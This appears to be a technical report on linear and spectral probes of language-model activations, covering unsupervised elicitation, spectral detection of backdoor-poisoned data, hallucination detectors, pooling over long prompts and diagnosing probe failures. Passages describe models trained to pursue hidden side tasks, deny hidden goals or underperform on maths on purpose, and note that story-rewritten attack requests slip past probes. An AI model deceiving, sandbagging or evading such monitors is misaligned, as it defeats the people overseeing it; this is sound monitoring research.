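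A relative criterion still can't distinguish between two properties that both flip within every pair. Schouten and Bloem find that CCS gives unreliable results on datasets that do not isolate a single such property. On one of these, a set of questions about whether one sentence implies another, CCS's accuracy at the answer word averaged 71% over 30 random starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

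### Tests with more realistic distractions

Random words are an artificial distraction. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested PCA, CCS and several prompting methods on data closer to real use. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B received a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem. One of the two, chosen at random, also had extra punctuation, a different tense or the approval of a character in the prompt. In another test, political statements had separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning, and the prompt specified which one the method should recover.

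Most methods recovered the most prominent property regardless of the prompt, so they did well when the prompt specified political leaning and badly when it specified factual correctness. For online comments, the prominent property they recovered was toxicity.

Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%, and trained on computer commands of which 50%, 99% or 100% were harmless. Under the two-class model, PCA should perform poorly when the classes are imbalanced, because the spike shrinks as one class becomes rare and vanishes when it is absent. Performance fell, and no method was reliable on any of the challenges. Combining unlabelled data with labels from an easier task sometimes helped, as did using several unsupervised probes together, but neither was reliable.

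Other unsupervised methods have the same difficulty. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are consistent and easy for a model to predict from one another. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the method did no better than guessing, although a simple word search would have solved the task. The information was present, but without labels or a description, nothing identified it as the property to look for.

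### The Spectral Identifiability Principle

Spectral methods can also check whether an estimated set of directions is stable. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes such a check for probes that use only the k leading eigenvectors of the matrix

Γ = E[xxᵀ]

This matrix is the covariance without the mean subtracted. The eigengap is the difference between its k-th and (k + 1)-th eigenvalues. If the estimated matrix differs from Γ by at most E along any direction, the largest angle Θ between the estimated and true subspaces satisfies

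sin Θ ≤ E / eigengap

Under further assumptions, the same ratio limits how often a probe in the estimated subspace disagrees with the best linear probe in the true one. The resulting rule, which Huang calls the Spectral Identifiability Principle, is that the probe is stable if the estimation error is smaller than the eigengap. To estimate the error, a researcher splits the data in two, computes the matrix on each half and takes half the difference between the two matrices.

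Huang tested the rule only on artificial data, with 100 to 1,000 examples from Gaussian and heavier-tailed distributions. The measured angles stayed within the bound, and the probe's errors rose sharply below about 500 examples. With heavy tails, clipping extreme values made the subspace more stable. The best cut-off was between the 51st and 53rd percentiles, but the paper's search range for neural networks covers only the 80th to the 98th.

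Passing the test is weak evidence that a probe will be accurate. The formula for Γ contains no label, so Γ would be the same for any other property of the same texts, although Huang writes that it captures how the activations relate to the label. In the two-direction example, the eigengap is about 25 and the estimation error with 1,000 examples is typically about 1, so the leading direction passes easily. Yet the best probe along that direction is only 54% accurate. A probe using both directions would reach 84%, but the bound does not show this because it compares the first probe only with others in the same subspace. Γ is also computed without subtracting the mean, so its leading eigenvector may even reflect an offset that all the activations share, which is very stable but useless for classification.

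Barely passing the test guarantees little. If the error is 90% of the eigengap, the bound still allows an angle of 64° between the true and estimated subspaces. The test can also be too strict. In the two-class model with D = 1, the error falls below the eigengap only at about 294,000 messages, when the leading component already has a cosine of 0.86 with the true direction. This fits Huang's description of the condition as sufficient but not necessary. A researcher could use the test to decide whether to trust a subspace, but would still need labelled examples to find out whether the subspace is useful.

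### Poisoned training data

Spectral methods are better suited to finding a small, distinct group than to dividing a dataset in half. In a backdoor attack, someone adds training examples that contain a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, and gives them the same wrong label. The trained network then assigns that label to any input that contains the trigger. Among the examples with that label, the poisoned ones may form a small cluster in activation space. In 2018, Tran and colleagues proposed scoring each example by its squared distance from the average along the leading principal component, then removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the network.

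The squared distance works because the average lies close to the clean majority. If 5% of the examples are poisoned and their activations have shifted by 1, the average moves by 0.05. The clean group then lies 0.05 from the average and the poisoned group 0.95. But PCA has to find the right direction first. If the shift is along the quiet direction of the earlier example, the poisoned examples raise the variance there only from 0.01 to 0.0575. The variance in the noisy direction is 25, so the leading component follows that direction and doesn't separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

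Whitening can solve this problem if it uses the covariance of the clean examples. The clean examples then have a variance of 1 in both directions, and the poisoned group raises the total variance in the quiet direction to 5.75, so PCA finds that direction. Whitening with the covariance of all the examples would fail because the total variance would be 1 in every direction, and PCA could not tell the directions apart. In 2021, Hayase and colleagues therefore used robust estimation, which limits the influence of outliers, to approximate the clean covariance without knowing which examples were poisoned.

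Robust whitening needs a majority group to estimate the ordinary variation. If half the messages are complaints, neither class consists of outliers, so there is no basis for excluding either from the estimate. The poisoned group also has to be well separated from the rest. In the example, its shift is ten times the standard deviation in that direction, whereas the classes in this report's weak-signal examples are only 0.5 to 1 standard deviations apart.

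### Hallucination detection from eigenvalues

Some detectors use the eigenvalues themselves as input to a classifier. EigenTrack does this to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. As the model writes, EigenTrack takes the activations of the most recent tokens from several layers and computes the eigenvalues of their covariance. It summarises them in 22 numbers, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between eigenvalues and the distance between their distribution and the one expected of pure noise. A small recurrent network then processes these summaries in order and classifies the response. Ettori and colleagues trained this network with labels, so its results do not show what a spectral method can do without labels.

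They compared it with four earlier detectors. SelfCheckGPT needs several responses to the same prompt, LapEigvals uses eigenvalues computed from the model's attention, and INSIDE and HaloScope use its activations. The AUROCs on three sizes of LLaMa were:

| Method | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | 0.842 | 0.861 | 0.894 |
| LapEigvals | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.871 |
| HaloScope | 0.820 | 0.827 | 0.861 |
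| INSIDE | 0.753 | 0.831 | 0.810 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.739 | 0.804 | 0.809 |

The way the answers were labelled limits what we can conclude from these figures. For each passage of text, the model answered either the original question or an unrelated one written by another model. The labels treated answers to original questions as factual and answers to unrelated ones as hallucinated, and a further model checked them. A detector could therefore score well by recognising that the question did not fit the passage, which is easier than recognising a false answer to a sensible question.

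The proposed explanation is also uncertain. Ettori and colleagues suggest that activations lose structure and become more like random noise during a hallucination. They found that hallucinated responses were closer to the noise distribution and had more evenly spread eigenvalues, but the sum of their largest eigenvalues was higher, which does not obviously indicate less structure. The noise distribution also assumes that activations are independent and have equal variance in every direction, and activations from successive tokens in a real model satisfy neither condition. With windows of only 50 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, even in ideal noise, any signal that added less than about nine times the noise variance would be hidden.

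EigenTrack's advantage nearly disappeared on a related task, distinguishing general questions from legal ones. On the 7B model, its AUROC was 0.924, compared with 0.921 and 0.920 for two simpler methods that used no labels from the legal questions. The hallucination comparison leaves out an ordinary probe trained on the activations with the same labels. Eigenvalues do not change when all the activations rotate together, so they discard the directions such a probe relies on. Only a comparison with that probe could show whether the eigenvalues make the information easier to extract.

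## Which kinds of amplification can raise accuracy?

When the classes overlap along even the best direction, amplifying the signal can raise accuracy only if it increases the distance between the classes relative to the scatter within them.

### Scaling and added vectors

Multiplying every activation by 10 moves the class means ten times as far apart and makes the scatter ten times as large, so the separation D, AUROC and the best possible accuracy all stay the same. A penalty on the probe's weights matters less after scaling, because smaller weights now give the same scores, but reducing the penalty would do the same. Stretching the activations along a single direction is an invertible linear map, so, like whitening, it doesn't change how well the best unrestricted linear probe performs.

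Adding the same vector to every activation at a layer shifts all the scores of a probe on that layer equally. A new threshold cancels the shift, so the probe's accuracy does not improve.

Adding a vector may make a probe on a later layer more accurate, because the layers in between are nonlinear. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes max(0, x), where x averages −1 for complaints and −2 for other messages, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The output is practically always 0 for both classes. Adding 3 to x moves the averages to 2 and 1, so the output preserves the difference. But a probe on x itself would have a D of 3.3 with or without the added 3. The added vector only prevents a later step from discarding the information, and a vector in the opposite direction can make a step discard information that it would otherwise have kept.

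### Averaging several readings

Averaging can increase D. Suppose a researcher has m scores, or readings, for each message, perhaps from different tokens or layers. Each reading has the same difference between class means and the same standard deviation σ within a class, and the noise in any two readings has correlation ρ. The average has the same difference between class means, but its variance within a class is only

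σ²·(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

The separation therefore rises from D to

D·√(m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ))

For D = 0.5, the formula Φ(D/2) then gives these accuracies:

| Readings (m) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Averaging removes only the noise that differs between readings. The noise they share remains, so the separation cannot exceed D/√ρ. In a language model, a message's topic, length and tone probably affect many of its tokens and layers in similar ways, so much of the noise is shared. A researcher can estimate ρ by subtracting the class averages from two sets of scores and correlating what remains. If some readings are better than others, the Fisher discriminant on the m scores gives better weights than equal ones.

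### Pooling over tokens

The easiest way to get more readings is to use the activations at every token of the message. The model has already computed them, so pooling them takes almost no extra compute. The last token's activation already identifies the whole prompt, so in principle pooling adds no Shannon information and can only make the existing information easier to extract.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six ways of turning token activations into one score:

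- the score of the last token
- the mean score over all tokens
- the highest score of any token
- the highest mean over any 40 consecutive tokens
- a weighted mean in which tokens with higher scores count for more
- attention, a weighted mean in which the probe learns separately how much each token should count

An attention probe learns two directions, q and v. It scores each token's activation xₜ as vᵀxₜ and gives the token the weight

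aₜ = exp(qᵀxₜ) / Σ exp(qᵀxₛ), summed over all tokens s

The weights add up to 1, and the probe's output is the weighted mean of the scores.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic messages and tested them on six other collections, including medical notes and requests to use software tools. Attention and the two kinds of mean that cover all tokens did best, with small differences between them. Using only the last token gave consistently poor results. The researchers suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on context spread across all of it.

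The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on the six collections. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, it found 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model classifier found 55%. Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled both the training and the test data, so the scores partly reflect how GPT-4o classifies high-stakes conversations.

Such a probe can be combined with a separate language model, whose errors may be less correlated with the probe's. McKenzie and colleagues averaged the two scores for the conversations where the probe was least certain. This improved results even when the language model was a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model that did worse than the probe.

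Mean pooling is not always better than using the last token. The research group EleutherAI tested probes on activations from two small Gemma models. Mean pooling generally did better on one group of text-classification datasets, and the last token on another. An attention probe with eight sets of weights, called heads, mostly outperformed mean pooling on the first group but was not clearly better than the last token on the second. An attention probe can match a last-token probe by putting all its weight on the last token, so in principle it should never be worse, and its mixed results must come from training.

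### When the signal is in only a few tokens

Averaging assumes that every reading contains the signal. If only L of T tokens contain it, the mean keeps only L/T of the difference between the classes. With independent noise, the separation of the pooled score is

D·L/√T

A single token with D = 5 is enough for 99% accuracy if its position is known. In a message of 1,000 tokens, mean pooling reduces D to 0.16 and accuracy to 53%.

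Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but any other token can then cause a false alarm. With a threshold four standard deviations above the ordinary average, this method detects about 84% of these 1,000-token messages and flags about 3% of the others. In a text of a million tokens, about 32 ordinary tokens would exceed the same threshold, so the method would flag nearly every harmless text of that length.

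Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested prompts of nearly this length. Their probes had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. To make long prompts, the researchers surrounded short requests with entire code repositories. The long harmless prompts had more than 900,000 tokens on average. Only the last probe in the table had long prompts in its training data:

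| Pooling rule | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average of linear scores | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest token score for each head, added up | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within windows of ten tokens, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
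| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean-pooled probe found most short attacks but almost no long ones. Rules based on the highest token score or the highest moving average found nearly all the long attacks but flagged many more harmless prompts. A version of the fourth rule with 20 heads found all the long attacks but also flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum gave a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms, because it reduces noise without mixing in the rest of the prompt.

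The thresholds came from short prompts, which may explain some of the missed attacks. Pooling over a million tokens reduces both the difference between the classes and the spread of the scores, so a lower threshold for long prompts might catch some of those attacks.

Learned attention can also be diluted, because its weights have to add up to 1. Suppose ten relevant tokens each get 1,000 times as much weight as any other token. Together they have 91% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 1% in a prompt of a million. Training on long prompts can teach the probe to weight the relevant tokens more heavily, but in Kramár and colleagues' experiments it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

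Better pooling did not help much with every kind of attack. When another model had rewritten the requests as stories, the mean-pooled probe missed 47.6% of them, the ordinary attention probe 43.4% and the probe with ten-token windows 42.5%, so dilution can't be the main cause of these errors.

Probes can also err on short prompts. McKenzie and colleagues found that asking for a travel itinerary before a harmful request could lower their probe's score. In another example, their attention probe gave "jammer" a high score but put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

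### The attention recovery theorem

*How Does Attention Help?* (Seddik, 2026) shows mathematically how the choice of pooling weights affects the search for a weak direction without labels. It considers a vocabulary of V tokens, each with a fixed vector of d numbers. Half the vectors have mean μ and half have mean −μ, and all have Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every direction. Each of the T tokens in a sequence is chosen by drawing a sign and then a random token from the half of the vocabulary with that sign.

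The signs at different positions may be correlated. Their correlations form a matrix R, whose entry for two positions is the average product of their signs. Weights w, which add up to 1 and are the same for every sequence, pool the T vectors into one. PCA then searches the pooled vectors for the direction of μ. Two numbers determine how the weights affect the search:

α = wᵀRw and κ = ‖w‖²

The signal variance in the pooled vectors is α‖μ‖², and the noise variance is proportional to κ. Even with unlimited sequences, the leading component contains information about the direction only if

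(α/κ)·‖μ‖² > d/V + √(d/V)

This is a version of the spiked-model threshold. Adding more sequences does not reduce it to zero, because all sequences draw from the same V vectors, so the random pattern in these vectors never averages out. A second threshold applies when the number of sequences is limited. Increasing α/κ makes both thresholds easier to pass.

The best weights are proportional to the leading eigenvector of R, provided the eigenvector's entries do not sum to zero, and they make α/κ equal to the largest eigenvalue of R. For example, if the first L positions always have the same sign and the others are independent, the best weights are equal on the first L positions and zero elsewhere. With these weights, α/κ is L, compared with L²/T + (T − L)/T for mean pooling.

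With L = 3, T = 10, d = 500 and V = 800, the results are:

| Weights | α/κ | Smallest separation between token classes that PCA can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 1.6 | 1.88 |
| Simple causal attention | 2.3 | 1.56 |
| Best weights | 3.0 | 1.37 |

The theorem uses a limited form of attention. In the version Seddik analyses, the first position keeps its own vector, each later position averages almost equally over the positions before it, and a final step averages the results. Early tokens get more weight, whatever they contain, because they enter more of these averages. This helps in the example only because the signal is at the beginning. A real attention probe can give more weight to different tokens in each text, which the theorem does not cover.

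The model also assumes short sequences of fixed length and equal noise in every direction. Its results concern finding the direction of μ, not classifying sequences. For example, the signs of the independent positions add variance along μ, which helps PCA find the direction, but they don't help predict the sign of the first three positions. Seddik also tested classification in simulations, where the label was the majority sign of those three positions. The best weights gave the highest accuracy, followed by causal attention and then mean pooling.

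### Combining layers

Different layers can also provide several readings of the same token. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the activation at that layer is the total so far. Neighbouring layers therefore share much of their noise, so averaging their scores may do little to raise accuracy. A linear probe that receives both activations can also subtract one from the other, which leaves only what the layers in between have added.

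Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested whether probes benefit more from extra weights or from access to more tokens and layers. They trained four probes on 152,980 transcripts, labelled according to whether the model's last reply contradicted something established earlier in the conversation. All the probes used the same six layers. These are the results on held-out transcripts for Qwen3.5-397B:

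| Probe | Input | Number of weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One token, each layer separately | 25,000 | 0.925 |
| Small neural network | One token, each layer separately | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
| Covariance probe | Many tokens, all six layers together | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Small transformer | Many tokens, all six layers together | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

The covariance probe reduces each token's six activations to 64 numbers, then uses their mean over the tokens and how they vary together. It had about half as many weights as the small neural network but did much better, which suggests that the wider input mattered more than the number of weights. The two inputs differed in both tokens and layers, though, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

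The table probably exaggerates the difference. The first two AUROCs are averages over six single-layer probes, whereas the study's later tests average the six scores for each example, which may reduce noise. The probes behind the first two AUROCs were also still improving at the highest learning rate the researchers tried.

The advantage was less consistent on new data. In SHADE-Arena, a collection of tests for sabotage, a language model carries out an ordinary task with software tools, and in half the runs it also has instructions to pursue a hidden side task. The probes had to flag the steps from the start of the side task onwards. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the other steps, they found these shares:

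| Model | Linear | Small neural network | Covariance probe | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 30.5% | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1% | 28.6% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.1% | 29.9% |

Access to more tokens and layers helped greatly on Kimi K3, but the linear probe did best on Nemotron-3 Ultra. On the larger models other than Kimi K3, the four probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the small neural network used training settings chosen on Qwen, which lowered its held-out AUROC from 0.946 to 0.917, so poor settings may explain part of its disadvantage.

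### Subtracting matched pairs

Correlated noise limits averaging, but it makes subtraction more effective. Suppose two readings of the same message respond to the class in opposite ways, so that complaints raise one score and lower the other by the same amount. Subtracting one from the other doubles the difference between the classes and cancels the noise they share. If the noise has correlation ρ, the separation becomes

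D·√(2/(1 − ρ))

With D = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, this gives a separation of 2.2 and an accuracy of 0.87. Averaging two readings that respond in the same way, with the same correlation, would leave accuracy at about 0.60. If only one reading responds to the class, subtraction multiplies D by 1/√(2(1 − ρ)), so it helps only when ρ is above 0.5. With ρ = 0.9, accuracy is then 0.71. If both respond equally in the same direction, subtraction removes the signal.

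The researcher must be able to create the pair without knowing the label. For a new customer message, nobody can supply a version that is identical except for being a complaint. But the researcher can always add a question to the message and run the model with each possible answer, as contrast-consistent search does.

Hollinsworth and colleagues use such pairs to detect false statements and sabotage. After each step of a task, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They calculate the probe's score once with "No." as the model's answer and once with "Yes.", then subtract one from the other. If the model has pursued a side task, "No." is false and "Yes." is true, and the reverse holds if it hasn't. The difference should respond to the property being detected, while much of the effect of the task, the tools and the length of the transcript cancels out.

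### Asking the model to compute the property

The added question may help even without the subtraction. A model doesn't need to compute whether a message is a complaint if that doesn't affect the next word. If the prompt ends with that question, the next word depends on the answer, so the model may compute the property in a form that a linear probe can read. Adding the question requires another forward pass, but the model can reuse its computations for the earlier text.

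The wording of the question can matter. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the general question above with one about actions against the user's intent and one about a hidden side task. On SHADE-Arena, the choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 for the smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 for Qwen models with nine billion parameters or more. Asking about a hidden side task gave the best result in 29 of the 36 combinations of model and probe. Researchers can ask such a specific question only if they know the kind of misconduct in advance.

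When the model computes the answer, its own output may reveal as much as a probe. The simplest baseline compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers. In tests on eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, this baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the small transformer probe. But on SHADE-Arena, the best probe for each of the three largest models found more sabotage steps than this baseline when both wrongly flagged 1% of the other steps.

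For a fixed model, neither the pairs nor the questions give the activations more Shannon information about the original text. They only change how easily a probe can extract the information, as the hidden units did in the XOR example. New information has to come from outside that text, for example from another message by the same customer. Words the model writes later can also add information about random choices it had not yet made.

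The hidden goals are a different case because the label depends on the model as well as the text. Two models can give the same denial when only one of them is lying. Nobody can tell which one from the transcript alone, but the models' weights differ, and so do their activations. On one set of such denials, the transformer probe separated lies from true statements with an AUROC of 0.995.

It did much worse on a model trained to give wrong answers to maths problems on purpose, with an AUROC of only 0.63. When the conversation already contained an example of this behaviour, AUROC rose to 0.93. The example is evidence of the goal, so part of the improvement may come from new information in the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, without the example, the model did not necessarily represent itself as having the goal, in which case the probe would have had little to amplify.

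Adding relevant text can also make a property harder to extract. When Hollinsworth and colleagues left the earlier written reasoning in the SHADE-Arena transcripts, the AUROC of probes on the small Nemotron-3 Nano fell by 0.13 to 0.17, leaving some at chance. The longer transcripts still contained everything in the shorter ones. But only 5.5% of the probes' training transcripts included any reasoning, so it may have changed the activations in ways the probes had rarely encountered. For Nemotron-3 Ultra, the same change moved AUROC by less than 0.02.

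## How can one find out why a particular probe fails?

A researcher can often find out why a probe fails with a few tests, starting with those that take the least work. Comparing AUROC with accuracy requires only the scores the probe has already produced. Plotting learning curves, comparing directions and trying other classifiers require new fits on stored activations. Pooling more tokens or layers usually means running the model again, and collecting new labels tends to take the most work.

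The researcher should first divide the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets. The validation set is for choosing between layers and methods, and the test set is for one final measurement.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

The table follows the order of cost:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC is clearly above 0.5, but accuracy is no better than always giving the more common answer | Misplaced threshold or rare class | Choose the threshold again on validation data | New threshold |
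| AUROC is good on the original data but near or below 0.5 on new data | The probe learned a correlate | Train and test on the new data | More varied training data |
| AUROC is high on training examples but near 0.5 on validation examples, and separate samples give different directions | Too few examples | Plot AUROC against the number of training examples | More labels, a stronger penalty or fewer dimensions |
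| Separate samples give the same direction, but only until one subtracts the averages of groups such as long and short messages | Shared offset | Train within matched groups | Balanced groups |
| Separate samples give the same direction even then, and AUROC is equally low on training and validation examples | Overlap along the mean difference | Fit a regularised discriminant | The discriminant, if it does better |
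| A quadratic probe or small neural network clearly beats the best linear probe | Nonlinear code | Test the quadratic probe's leading axis alone | Squared score along that axis, or the larger probe |
| All these classifiers level off at the same low score | Noise at this token and layer, or labels that the text does not settle | Pool more tokens and layers, and ask a second person to label a sample | Pooling or better labels |

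The researcher could sort the messages into bands by length and subtract each band's average activation from the activations in that band. If the direction came only from length, mostly noise will remain, and two new estimates of the direction from separate samples will disagree. If nearly all the messages in a band are complaints, the subtraction also removes part of the real signal, so each band should contain both classes.

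### Learning curves and sample size

A learning curve shows a probe's score on validation examples as the training set grows. It is most useful when plotted alongside the probe's score on the training examples. If the two curves have met at a low value, more examples of the same kind won't help this classifier. If the training curve is still far above the validation curve, more examples will probably help.

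A validation curve that looks flat does not by itself rule out too little training data as the cause. In the equal-variance model with D = 0.5, accuracy barely rises between 1,000 and 10,000 messages, and most of the improvement comes later.

A small test set can also hide a weak signal. If the scores are unrelated to the label, the AUROC on n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples has a standard deviation of √((n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12n₊n₋)). This is 0.058 for 50 examples of each class and 0.018 for 500. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use this formula to work out what a test can detect. For two equally common classes, their result implies that n test examples give an 80% chance of detecting a separation D of about 5.1/√n at the 5% level. With 100 test examples, D would have to be about 0.5, even if the probe used the best direction. Detecting half that separation takes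 four times as many examples.

In an example from Hai and Li, someone uses a probe to check a model for gender stereotypes. The probe has an AUROC of 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", 0.70 on ordinary text where seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on 100 sentences with even fewer such mentions. The last figure is less than one standard deviation above chance, but the test is too underpowered to show that the model is unbiased.

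The same example shows why every classifier may level off at the same score. Suppose a share α of the texts contains evidence about the label and the rest contain none. Even if a probe separates the first group perfectly, Hai and Li's formula limits its AUROC to

1 − (1 − α)²/2

For α = 0.3, the limit is about 0.75. Tests with neural networks confirmed that it also applies to nonlinear probes. A researcher who suspects this cause can measure AUROC separately on the texts in which an annotator finds evidence.

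When one class is rare, the number of examples in that class matters most. In the equal-variance model, the squared error of the estimated mean difference is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋. With five examples of each class, this sum is 0.40. Adding 1,745 negative examples reduces it to 0.20, about the same as adding five examples of each class. Even an unlimited number of negatives would not reduce the error more than doubling both classes does.

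Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, measured the benefit of extra negatives on two tasks. Their probes had to recognise spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B. They compared balanced training sets with sets containing 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty:

| Positive examples | AUROC gain from extra negatives, spam | AUROC gain from extra negatives, dishonesty |
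|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

With 50 or more positives, a shortage of negatives no longer limited the probes' performance. If a probe for a similarly easy property fails with 100 positives, the researcher should look for another cause before collecting more data. The result may not extend to weak signals, which can require thousands of examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples where the model gave the right answer, used one layer per model and averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC.

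### An invented case

A company wants to detect complaints in its email. It has 4,000 labelled emails, half of them complaints, and uses 2,400 for training, 800 for validation and 800 for testing. Its existing mean-difference probe was computed from activations at the last token of chat messages. On the validation emails, the probe has an accuracy of 0.52 and an AUROC of 0.60.

With 400 validation emails in each class, an AUROC of 0.60 is about five standard deviations above chance, so the probe has extracted some information. But this AUROC corresponds to a D of only 0.36, and a new threshold raises accuracy to just 0.57, so the main problem is how the probe ranks the emails.

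The company next computes the mean difference from emails instead of chat messages. AUROC is 0.60 with 600 training emails and 0.61 with either 1,200 or 2,400, and it is no higher on the training emails. Two directions computed from separate halves of the training set have a cosine similarity of 0.96, which falls only to 0.94 after the company subtracts the averages for long and short emails. The probe therefore fails because the classes overlap along a stable direction, not because of the change of data, a lack of examples or email length.

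A regularised discriminant on the same activations reaches 0.80, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.72. Its learning curve rises from 0.71 through 0.76 to 0.80 and has not levelled off, so more labels would now help. A quadratic probe also reaches 0.80, and a small neural network reaches 0.79. With 800 emails, these differences are too small to be meaningful, and they give no evidence that the information is encoded nonlinearly.

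Finally, the company runs the model again and averages the activations over all tokens. A discriminant on these averages reaches 0.90, or an accuracy of about 0.82. Some of the evidence was apparently easier to extract from earlier tokens than from the last one.

### Telling a recovered signal from an artefact

The more layers and methods a researcher tries, the more likely it is that one of them will do well by luck. Suppose the labels are unrelated to the activations, and the researcher tests one probe at each of 32 layers on the same 100 examples. If the results were independent, the best AUROC would be about 0.62 on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real average would be lower, though still above 0.5. Scoring the chosen probe on the untouched test set corrects for this. In the invented case, the chosen probe has an AUROC of 0.89 on the test emails, slightly below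 the 0.90 that led the company to choose it.

Refitting the probe on shuffled labels tests whether its score could have arisen by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the entire training, and scores the new probe on held-out examples in the same way as the real one. Repeating this many times gives a null distribution, the range of scores to expect when activations and labels are unrelated. A control task instead measures how much a probe can memorise.

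In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) shows how many shuffles this takes. To test whether language models can report changes to their own computation, Ferrara altered the activations at layer 16 in some runs, then asked the model in every run whether anything had changed. For two of the models, Ferrara also trained linear probes to distinguish altered from unaltered runs, using 144 activations for training and 48 for testing. Compared with a chance level of 50%, probe accuracy was 95.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% on Mistral-7B.

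In 200 shuffled refits per model, accuracy averaged close to 50%, with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The 95th percentile was 62.5%, so getting 30 of the 48 test examples right would not have been good evidence of a signal. No shuffled probe reached the accuracy of the real one.

Ferrara's software originally rejected a result if any shuffled probe scored more than 10 points away from chance. Both models failed this rule with five shuffles, when the largest deviations were 12.5 and 10.4 points. With 200 shuffles, the largest deviations were 22.9 and 20.8 points. The largest deviation tends to grow with the number of shuffles, so the rule penalises a more careful test. Comparing the real score with a percentile of the null distribution avoids this problem.

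The number of shuffles also limits the p-value. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

where m is the number of shuffles and b is how many of them score at least as high as the real labels. Five shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.17, but 200 can give 0.005. More shuffles do not make the null distribution narrower, because its width depends mainly on the size of the test set. The number of correct guesses in 48 coin flips has a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points, almost the same as in Ferrara's shuffled refits.

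Many researchers instead use b/m, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would have a p-value of exactly zero, and these would remain significant after any correction for multiple tests.

A search over layers raises the same issue. If a researcher tests 32 layers separately at an overall significance level of 5%, one of them must reach a p-value of about 0.0016, which requires about 640 shuffles per layer. Alternatively, the researcher can repeat the search in every shuffle and record only the best layer's score. Then 200 shuffles are enough, because the null distribution already includes the effect of choosing a layer.

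Shuffling the labels can't reveal that a probe has learned a correlate of the label. If complaints are longer than other messages, shuffling also breaks the link between label and length, so a probe that detects only length will still pass the test. Detecting this requires a baseline that uses length alone, or new data in which length and label are unrelated. In the invented case, length alone has an AUROC of 0.57 and the chosen probe has 0.84 on emails from another department, so most of the probe's gain over chance appears to come from something other than length.

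New data can also show that an improvement was specific to the original dataset. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied their email probes to text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives and lowered it by 0.011 with 50 to 150. The share of spam found at a 1% false-alarm rate fell in both cases.

### Why failure does not prove absence

If every method in the table fails on a test set large enough to detect even a weak signal, the researcher can put an upper limit on how well these probes work. For example, an AUROC of 0.51 on 5,000 examples of each class makes it unlikely that the probe's true AUROC is above 0.52. But the limit doesn't apply to untried classifiers, which might still extract information that these probes missed.

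Ferrara's results show how much a reasonable probe can miss. On Mistral-7B, the probe at layer 16, where the change was made, misclassified a quarter of the test examples. The same kind of probe made no errors on 48 test examples at layers 20, 24 and 31. Those layers receive their input through layer 16, so its activations must already have contained the information. The layer-16 probe averaged activations over token positions, which may have lost some of that information.

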